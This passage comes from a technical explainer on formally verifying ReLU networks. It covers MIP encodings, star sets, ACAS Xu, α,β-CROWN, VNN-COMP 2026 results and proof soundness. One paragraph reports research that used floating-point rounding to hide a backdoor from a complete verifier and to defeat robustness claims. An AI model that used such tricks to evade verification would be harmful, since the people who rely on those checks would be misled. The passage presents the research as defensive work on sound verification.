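- h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 2a2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − a2)
- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1.

The four settings of the switches reproduce the four rows of the earlier table. With a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, for example, the constraints force h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = 0, so the objective is 2.5 − x1 − x2 and its minimum is 0.5. No other setting gives a lower minimum, so the program's minimum is 0.5. A general-purpose solver finds it by branch and bound, which discards groups of settings that can't contain a lower value than the best found so far.

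Only unstable neurons need a switch. If the input set is the square within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.6) in each coordinate, then z1 lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and z2 between −0.6 and −0.2. The first neuron is always on and the second always off, so an ordinary linear program is enough to find the minimum, which is 1.5.

The solver therefore benefits from knowing l and u accurately. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each neuron. They then solve linear programs for tighter limits, but only for neurons that still appear unstable. (As Sälzer and Lange note, the encoding needs finite limits, so in general the input set must be bounded.)

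On one classifier of handwritten digits, this took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits over all possible images instead of only those in the neighbourhood of the given image, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, as several earlier verifiers did, it rose to 77 minutes.

The same sensitivity may explain why Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, performed poorly in earlier tests by Katz and colleagues. It solved three of their eight simple queries quickly and timed out on the rest, whereas Reluplex solved all eight. Tjeng and colleagues later reported finding the smallest change that fools a digit classifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper instead of running it themselves.

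The number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. All three of these networks classify digits, and the input set allows each pixel to change by 0.1:

| Neurons | Unstable neurons (average) | Time per image (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |

The first two networks differ only in how they were trained. Tjeng and colleagues determined for every test image whether the first network could be made to fail, and found that it fails on exactly 4.38% of them, including those it misclassifies without any change. A strong attack had missed some of these failures, finding failures on only 4.11% of the images.

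Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any earlier complete verifier had handled, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. But this network, trained for robustness on small colour photographs, misclassified 73% of unmodified test images. The result shows that the verifier can handle a network this large, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on an accurate classifier of the same size.

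### Pushing a set through the layers

A verifier can compute every output that the input set can produce, instead of searching for one bad input. A layer's affine map turns a polytope into another polytope. ReLU then splits that polytope wherever a neuron's pre-activation changes sign, and sets the neuron's output to zero on the negative part. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that, as a result, if the input set is a union of polytopes, so is the output set.

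The main practical question is how to store the polytopes. A list of inequalities is awkward, because applying an affine map usually means converting the list into corners and back, which is slow in many dimensions. Bak and colleagues use star sets instead. A star set consists of all points c + Gα, where c is a fixed vector, G is a matrix and α ranges over a polytope P. The two operations that a network requires are then cheap:

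- The affine map Ax + b changes c to Ac + b and G to AG, and leaves P alone.
- A cut by an inequality d·x ≤ e adds one inequality to P, namely (dG)α ≤ e − d·c, and leaves c and G alone.

For the example network, P starts as the square, c as zero and G as the identity matrix, so α is the input. After the first affine map, G has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the star set is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The first neuron can have either sign, so the verifier makes two copies. It adds the inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 0 to one copy, and in the other it adds α1 + α2 ≤ 0 and sets the first row of G to zero. The second neuron splits each copy again. After the output layer, three of the four star sets cover the interval from 0.5 to 2.5 and the fourth is the single value 2.5. None reaches zero, so the network is safe on the square.

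With this starting point, P describes the part of the input set that has shared one activation pattern so far, and c and G give the local affine map up to the current layer. The method therefore lists the regions that intersect the input set, like the walks described earlier. If a final star set overlaps the unsafe outputs, adding the unsafe condition to P gives every failing input in that region, rather than a single counterexample.

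In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the aircraft networks below to compare the two ways of storing the sets. The version with ordinary polytopes timed out on most of the networks. The exact star-set version was 21 to 25 times as fast as Reluplex on the two properties they report.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to give one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The output with the lowest score determines the instruction.

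The developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this can't rule out a bad instruction somewhere between the tested cases. Katz and colleagues therefore used Reluplex to check ten properties. Some of the results from 2017 were:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
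| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the instruction is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the instruction is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

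Another property took 50 hours to prove on a single network, while some robustness checks around individual inputs finished in seconds. Simulations had suggested that the network differed from the lookup table, and the counterexample in the last row confirmed it. The developers planned to retrain the network.

A network can violate a rule without being faulty. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option for a distant aircraft. They later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction.

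By 2020, exact verification of these networks had become much faster. Bak and colleagues tested the first four properties on all 45 networks, 180 instances in total, with a limit of ten minutes each on a laptop. Their basic star-set method solved about 90 when it worked through the network one layer at a time, and about 120 when it followed each path to the output before starting the next. An improved version tried a quickly computed enclosing shape before solving a linear program to see whether a neuron could switch, and it solved about 145. With further refinements and 12 parallel threads, their tool nnenum solved all 180.

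These gains came from reducing the computation per step rather than the number of regions. On one property, nnenum and the older tool NNV both explored 338,600 paths, but nnenum was about 150 times as fast. For the strong-turn property that Reluplex had failed to resolve, the input set is the entire input space, and nnenum found a violation after exploring hundreds of millions of paths.

ACAS Xu is now a small benchmark, but verifiers are still tested on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu instances with a combined time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes each. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. The organisers added two harder families of ACAS Xu questions in 2026.

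On modest hardware, a verifier can still fail to finish some of the benchmark's instances. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) ran Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a single processor with a one-hour limit per instance. Marabou failed to finish 25 to 63 of the 170 instances, depending on which standard rule was used to choose the next neuron to split, and 23 with a rule learned from earlier runs.

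Exact methods are now used mostly as parts of larger tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines mixed-integer programming and star sets with faster approximate bounds.

One of the original ACAS Xu properties shows why such bounds help. It requires a score to stay below 1,500, and Bak and colleagues found that on one network the score never reaches 1. Their method still had to visit every region in the input set, whereas Neurify, which starts from a rough bound on the output, could prove the property almost immediately.

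## Splitting neurons and bounding the rest

A bound on a network's output can prove a property without visiting any particular region. If the bound is too rough, splitting a few neurons into "on" and "off" cases improves it. The strongest verifiers combine the two:

1. Compute limits l and u for every pre-activation on the input set.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by straight lines above and below it.
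3. Work back from the output to the inputs, which gives a linear lower bound on the output, and find the minimum of this bound over the input set.
4. If the minimum is positive, the property holds. If not, pick an unstable neuron and repeat the steps with the neuron on and again with it off.

This is branch and bound, with a fast approximate calculation in place of an exact one at each step.

### The triangle around a ReLU

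Suppose a pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On this interval the graph of h = ReLU(z) runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those three corners:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. Letting the switch a take any value between 0 and 1 in the neuron's mixed-integer constraints gives the same triangle. The triangle contains values of h that the neuron can't output, and the error is largest at z = 0.

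On the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1, both pre-activations of the example network lie in [−2, 2], so the top side of each triangle is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. The output is f = 2.5 − h1 − h2, and f is smallest when h1 and h2 are largest. Putting in the top sides gives

f ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z1 + 1) − (0.5z2 + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5(z1 + z2) = 0.5 − x1.

The minimum of this bound is −0.5, at x1 = 1, while the true minimum of f is 0.5. Interval arithmetic would give only −1.5, because it allows h1 and h2 to both equal 2, which no input achieves. The linear bound is tighter because it expresses both neurons in terms of the inputs, and here the x2 terms cancel.

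In a deeper network, the verifier makes the same substitution at every layer, replacing a neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is negative and its lower line if it is positive. It finds l and u for each layer in the same way, starting from the first. All of this is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of subproblems at once. Linear-programming solvers usually run on ordinary processors, and Li, Song and Li (2026) reject them for large searches for that reason in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

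### The search on the example network

The first bound, −0.5, is inconclusive because either the network may fail somewhere or the triangles may be too loose. The verifier therefore splits z1, and then z2 where necessary.

| Case | Lower bound on f | Minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | Split z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5 | None, proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 | Split z2 |
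| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | None, proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | None, proved |

When z1 ≤ 0, h1 is exactly 0, and the remaining triangle is tight enough. When z1 ≥ 0, h1 is exactly z1, but the bound is still −0.5 at (1, 1), where z2 = 0 and the triangle for z2 has its largest error. Splitting z2 removes that error.

Like Reluplex, the search closes three cases instead of four. In a network with 100 unstable neurons, closing a case after ten splits rules out all 2⁹⁰ on/off combinations of the other 90 neurons at once.

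### What α and β do

α,β-CROWN takes its name from two sets of numbers that it optimises while computing bounds.

The α values are slopes. The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but the substitution needs a single line. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and which is best depends on the question. The lower bound on f above didn't use these lines at all, but an upper bound does:

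f ≤ 2.5 − α1z1 − α2z2.

With both slopes at 1, this is 2.5 − 2x1, which can be as high as 4.5. With both at 0, it is 2.5, the exact maximum. A large network has too many interacting slopes for a simple rule to set them, so α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent. According to Ladner and colleagues, it optimises the bounds of the intermediate layers together with those of the output.

The β values make use of the split conditions. Suppose we want an upper bound on f in the case where both neurons are on, so that f = 2.5 − 2x1. Over the whole square this expression reaches 4.5 at x1 = −1, but neither neuron is on there. The bound is loose because it ignores the conditions z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, and no neurons are left to split. Since z1 and z2 are not negative in this case, we can add any non-negative multiple of them and still have an upper bound:

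f ≤ 2.5 − 2x1 + β1(x1 + x2) + β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, every term except the constant cancels, and the bound is 2.5 again. The βs are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. They would not change the bounds in the table above, because each bound already reaches its minimum at a point that satisfies the split conditions.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A triangle describes one neuron at a time, so it misses relationships between neurons. At the input (1, 0), for example, the two triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, although both outputs are really 1. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation may not. On the square,

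h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

is one. If both neurons are on, for instance, the left side is 2x1, which is at most x1 + 1 because x1 ≤ 1. The inequality also holds in the other three regions. It gives f ≥ 1.5 − x1, so f is at least 0.5, and the verifier needs no splits at all.

Finding useful cuts is the hard part. They can come from a mixed-integer solver or from the search itself. For example, if a verifier has ruled out neuron 3 being on while neuron 7 is off, their switches must satisfy a3 ≤ a7, and the verifier can use this inequality in other branches. α,β-CROWN includes both kinds of cut.

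In 2025 its developers added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes inputs that a bound has already shown to be safe. On the example network, the first bound f ≥ 0.5 − x1 proves that f is positive wherever x1 < 0.5, so the verifier can discard that part of the square. In the remaining region, both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2], and the top side of each triangle falls to 0.8z + 0.4. The new lower bound, 1.7 − 1.6x1, is at least 0.1, which also proves the property without a split.

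The developers report a reduction of over 50% in problem size and running time when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable. Their summary appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

### Which neuron to split next

The order of splits can greatly change the size of the search. Swisa and Katz give a small example with output −ReLU(2x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], and ask whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier splits first on the neuron with pre-activation 2x1, then x1 ≤ 0 in the half where that neuron is off, so x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Both neurons are then off and the output is 0, so the verifier can rule out that half. Splitting on x1 − x2 first rules out neither half, because each contains inputs for which the output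 is −0.5 or less.

Splitting the neuron with the widest range is a simple rule, but not always the best one, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. One neuron ranges over [−2, 18] and another over [−4, 4], and both affect the output equally. At the point where the bound fails, their pre-activations are 8 and 0, respectively. The wide neuron's upper line is 1 too high there and the narrow neuron's is 2 too high, so the narrow neuron is the better one to split.

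Their method, DRG-BaB, looks for errors at that point. In the example network, the bound 0.5 − x1 is lowest along the edge x1 = 1, and their tie-breaking rule selects (1, −1). The verifier first runs the network there to check for a real counterexample, but f = 0.5, so the point isn't one. At this point z1 = 0 and z2 = 2, so the upper line for z1 is too high by 1 and the one for z2 is exact. The whole error comes from z1, so the verifier splits that neuron. Li and colleagues report smaller search trees and shorter running times on two image datasets.

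The usual rules estimate the benefit of a split instead. BaBSR quickly scores every unstable neuron by how much splitting it should improve the bound. FSB, the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, tries splitting each of the neurons with the best BaBSR scores and keeps the best split.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try two splits in a row before choosing, but only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice matters most. The score they use in Marabou favors splits that settle similar numbers of neurons in each half. A split that settles *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so settling five in each half scores 2.3, while settling nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8.

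In Marabou with BaBSR, lookahead with a depth parameter of 5 raised the number of solved instances on one benchmark from 30 to 47, but with a depth of 4, 6 or 8 the number was 36. On several digit classifiers lookahead made almost no difference, and in two comparisons it solved slightly fewer instances. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues report average speedups of 15% to 24% on proofs that required splitting, and 413 solved instances instead of 411. The extra computation is worthwhile mainly on hard problems. In Marabou, the solving time rose from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds on one easy instance and fell from 538 to 66 seconds on a hard one.

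Swisa and Katz train a splitting rule by reinforcement learning. The program first imitates the existing rules and then learns by trial and error, with a penalty that grows with the number of splits needed below each choice. They trained it on about 5% of the queries, which took about two hours, and tested it on the rest. On robustness checks for one ACAS Xu network, it left 122 of 2,970 unfinished, compared with 144 for the best fixed rule and 563 for the worst. Its average time was 6% lower than the best rule's and 56% lower than the worst's. So the main benefit is that users don't need to know in advance which fixed rule will work, though they need a batch of similar queries to train on.

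### Saving work between searches

Many applications require a series of related checks, such as testing one radius after another to find the largest safe change to an image. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store each combination of on/off states that the verifier has ruled out, called a conflict, and reuse it in later searches. In the example network, the search rules out f being zero or less when z1 is off. This remains true on any smaller square inside the original one, so a later search there can skip that case. It may not hold on a larger square, so the method passes conflicts only from larger input sets to smaller ones.

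They added this to Marabou and tested it on 1,000 images of digits. The number of safe radii found within the time limit rose from 160 to 185, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly halves the input set, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. A third test looked for small sets of pixels that determine a classification, and the final sets were only about 0.5% smaller.

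*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves time within a single search. If the bound is far below zero, one more split is unlikely to close the case, so the method splits several neurons at once and doesn't compute the bounds in between. When a case closes, the method searches back along the path for the earliest point at which it could have closed, because closing it there covers more of the problem. On 500 problems, the method reduced average running times by 17% to 30%.

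The method works best if bounds improve with every split. Optimised α slopes don't guarantee this, because the verifier may settle on different lines after a split and get a worse bound. Ren and colleagues measured how often bounds get worse in α,β-CROWN. For four of their five networks, 97% to 99% of the paths through the search tree had no drop in the bound. For the fifth, 72% had none, although most of the drops were small and local.

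### Training a network to be easier to verify

Training can also make a network easier to verify by reducing the number of neurons that are unstable near the data. One approach penalizes neurons whose limits l and u have opposite signs around a training example. Another uses interval arithmetic to bound the worst-case output and trains the network to give the right answer even at that bound, which encourages weights for which simple bounds are tight. Both restrict what the network can learn, so they tend to reduce accuracy.

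A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for VNN-COMP 2026 shows the trade-off. It uses six convolutional networks whose training combined interval bounds with adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 2. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

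| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct within the radius | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 84% | 66% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57% | 35% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 58% | 35% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41% | 28% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 42% | 28% | 4.0% |

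Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach about 95% accuracy, well above these networks, especially at the larger radius. Training a network to resist attacks also lowers its accuracy, so only part of the gap comes from making the networks easier to verify.

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing without giving an answer. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At radius 2/255, the wide network has a lower proved accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many unresolved images. If all of those were safe, the wide network would have the higher proved accuracy, at about 75% compared with 73%.

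Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same. For example, a neuron that is always on outputs its input z. It can be replaced with ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c, which also equals z but uses two neurons that switch at z = c. The two strongest verifiers still solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances in 2026, but NNV solved only 57. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends on how it is written as well as on the function it computes.

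### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, so the maximum was 2,400. (Wrong verdicts cost points.)

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
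| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple, which finished ninth, is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes bounds with optimised α slopes, but never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of this gap comes from benchmarks on which it solved nothing, including some that already excluded the instances simple bounds could prove. But the gap also appears on ACAS Xu, where SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 provable instances and the three best tools proved all of them.

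α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Its name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI writes the code. Alongside established methods, Vibecheck has a GPU-based splitting search that its developers describe as possibly new. It had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks.

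The rankings depend partly on who proposes the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of them, and Bak was involved in three. Teams could also tune their tools to the benchmarks.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, but size was again a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties and Vibecheck proved 16, with the properties allowing changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. On Kaulen's much smaller networks, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 instances and Vibecheck 33. That benchmark is hard by design, since 18 of the instances had already timed out at 1,000 seconds.

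### What the proofs cover

Just under half of the instances in the main track concern small changes to a single input, such as slightly different pixel values in a test image. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the change is a tiny camera movement, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Such a proof covers every image within the given range, but not other photographs of the same object or larger changes in lighting or angle.

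The largest benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 instances based on sentences, such as users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, proving that it assigns the right class to every point in a box around a sentence and its generated rewordings. The verifier can't guarantee that the language model will place a new rewording inside that box.

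Other benchmarks cover broader questions. Some check that a database network's predictions stay within an error limit, or that its output rises when its input does. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, and the cersyve benchmark checks safety certificates for controllers over their entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance in both benchmarks, but the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and the cersyve networks have two to six.

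## Checking that a verdict is right

A proof that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample. The proof can be wrong because the verifier has a bug, or because it models the network with exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The computer rounds off the rest after every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, adding 2²⁴ (16,777,216) to 0.5 and then subtracting it gives 0 instead of 0.5, because the next 32-bit number above 2²⁴ is 2 larger and the sum rounds back down to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ from itself first and then adding 0.5 correctly gives 0.5.

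Suppose the example network passes f through one more ReLU neuron with a bias of 2²⁴, and the final layer subtracts 2²⁴ again. In exact arithmetic the output is unchanged, so its minimum on the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1 is still 0.5. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, can correctly prove that the formula's output is always positive. But a program that runs the network in 32 bits outputs 0 at (1, 0.5) and at every other input where f should be 1 or less, so the proof doesn't hold for that program.

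Ordinary networks don't contain constants like this. Rounding in a single 32-bit operation typically changes the result by at most 6 parts in 100 million, which matters only if the output is very close to the decision boundary. But verifiers often deal with such outputs, because a search for the largest safe change to an image ends at a radius where the worst-case margin is almost zero.

Solvers also have numerical tolerances. In the mixed-integer encoding, an off neuron has a = 0, and the constraint h ≤ u·a then forces its output h to zero. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and the upper limit u is 100,000, a neuron that should be off can output 1. This kind of error tends to produce a false counterexample, which running the network exposes. A false proof is more dangerous because it comes with no input to check. For example, if the true minimum is −0.0000001 and the solver returns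 0.0000001, the verifier reports a proof.

Researchers soon showed that an attacker could exploit these errors. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks in which small constants are rounded away when combined with large ones, as in the example above, and used them to hide a backdoor from a complete mixed-integer verifier. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this particular attack. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the errors can also be exploited in a network that was not maliciously designed. They searched efficiently for inputs to an already trained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

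Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must model floating-point arithmetic accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations. A conservative verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It can also require a margin: if it proves that f is at least 0.5 and that rounding can't change the output by more than 0.01, the program's output is positive too. (In the network with the large constants, rounding changes the output by 0.5, so this argument fails, as it should.)

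Few developers of competition tools claim to protect against rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but this guarantee doesn't cover the GPU computations it uses for larger networks. α,β-CROWN can use either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and using 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't rule them out.

### What counts as a counterexample

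Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample that worked on one machine could fail on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The number of wrong answers rose sharply:

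| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Change in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | −382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | −18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | −19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | −12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A more lenient rule produces more errors because every extra counterexample that the organisers accept makes other tools' proofs of the same property count as wrong answers. Each tool lost exactly as many proofs as it gained errors. One of them, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs from samples, so its "safe" verdicts are not real proofs. The other four tools lost 51 proofs between them, and some of those may have been correct.

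Suppose an output of the example network is unsafe if f ≤ 0.49995. The minimum on the square is 0.5, so a verifier that reports "no counterexample" is right. Another tool might submit the input (1.00005, 0.5), where f = 0.4999. This point lies just outside the square, but a check with a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts it. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, one for the original square and the other for a slightly larger one.

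Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced this in 2026. The organisers run each submitted input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

- If the input or the output misses the specification by more than the rule allows, the answer is wrong. Inputs get no tolerance at all, so (1.00005, 0.5) fails.
- If both meet the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
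- If the input is exact but the output passes only within 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

The point (1, 0.5) falls under the last rule, since f = 0.5 misses the limit by 0.00005. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a near miss no longer counts as evidence against a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference program also rounds its results. Using one fixed version of it makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they may still be wrong in exact arithmetic.

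### The errors in 2026

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one penalty in the main track:

| Tool | Penalties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest spread widely |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
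| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Tools were penalised for false proofs, but also for reporting a counterexample and then supplying an invalid one or none at all. Agate's developer found a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. Such a bug is fairly harmless because the check catches it. False proofs would be much more serious, but Ladner and colleagues don't say how many of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties or nnenum's 58 were for those.

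α,β-CROWN's single penalty was probably for a counterexample that failed the check. Under the rules, a proof counts as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool produced one for that problem.

The same rule means a false proof can go unnoticed. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of small vision transformers. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. The benchmark could not reveal the error because its designers had removed instances for which an attack found a counterexample.

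The benchmark is still in use. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, α,β-CROWN for 123, and no other tool for more than 111. ACT compares sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds, which can expose some bugs. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but the lack of penalties is weak evidence for that.

### Networks with known answers

One remedy is to test verifiers on problems whose answers are known. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark does this with 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. A network with one hidden layer encodes each formula. It is much like the network in the NP-completeness proof, but has two outputs. If every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula. The second output is positive if any input lies strictly between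 0 and 1, and the specification requires it to be zero or less.

If a verifier reports a proof for a satisfiable formula, it is wrong, even if no other tool finds a solution. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the correct verdict on all 100 instances. But the test networks contain only fully connected layers and ReLUs, so they can't expose bugs in the code for convolutions, pooling or attention.

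Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, took a different approach and trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples. For each network they did the following:

1. They generated 20 random inputs with random labels, and a box of allowed changes around each.
2. For ten of the inputs, they chose a random point near the edge of the box and gave it the wrong label.
3. They trained the network to misclassify these ten points by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make it classify the rest of every box correctly. The training reused attacks from the last 300 rounds, because otherwise fixing one weak spot tended to reopen another.
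4. They ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted points that these attacks missed.

Because of the ten inputs without planted points, developers cannot assume that every "safe" verdict is wrong. Across 26 networks, 206 hidden counterexamples survived. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the planted points were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 from inputs that the network classified correctly, in boxes that extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. This helps explain why attacks miss them.

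Three established verifiers reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which was written for windows that each start where the previous one ends. When windows overlapped, it gave wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on a network with the S-shaped tanh activation and on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

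None of the tested tools gave a false proof on the networks made only of convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs. The average-pooling bug is still a warning, because average pooling is linear and should be easy to bound. It also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition has two new networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team also proposed the benchmark, found valid counterexamples for 45 problems and Vibecheck for 39, so the best tools can now find most of the hidden counterexamples. As attacks improve, such a test stays useful only if it gets new counterexamples that they miss.

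### Proofs that another program can check

Testing can expose a faulty verifier, but it can't show that a particular proof is right. For that, the verifier can output a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the certificate can consist of the tree of splits and, for each closed case, a list of multipliers that combine known inequalities into a contradiction.

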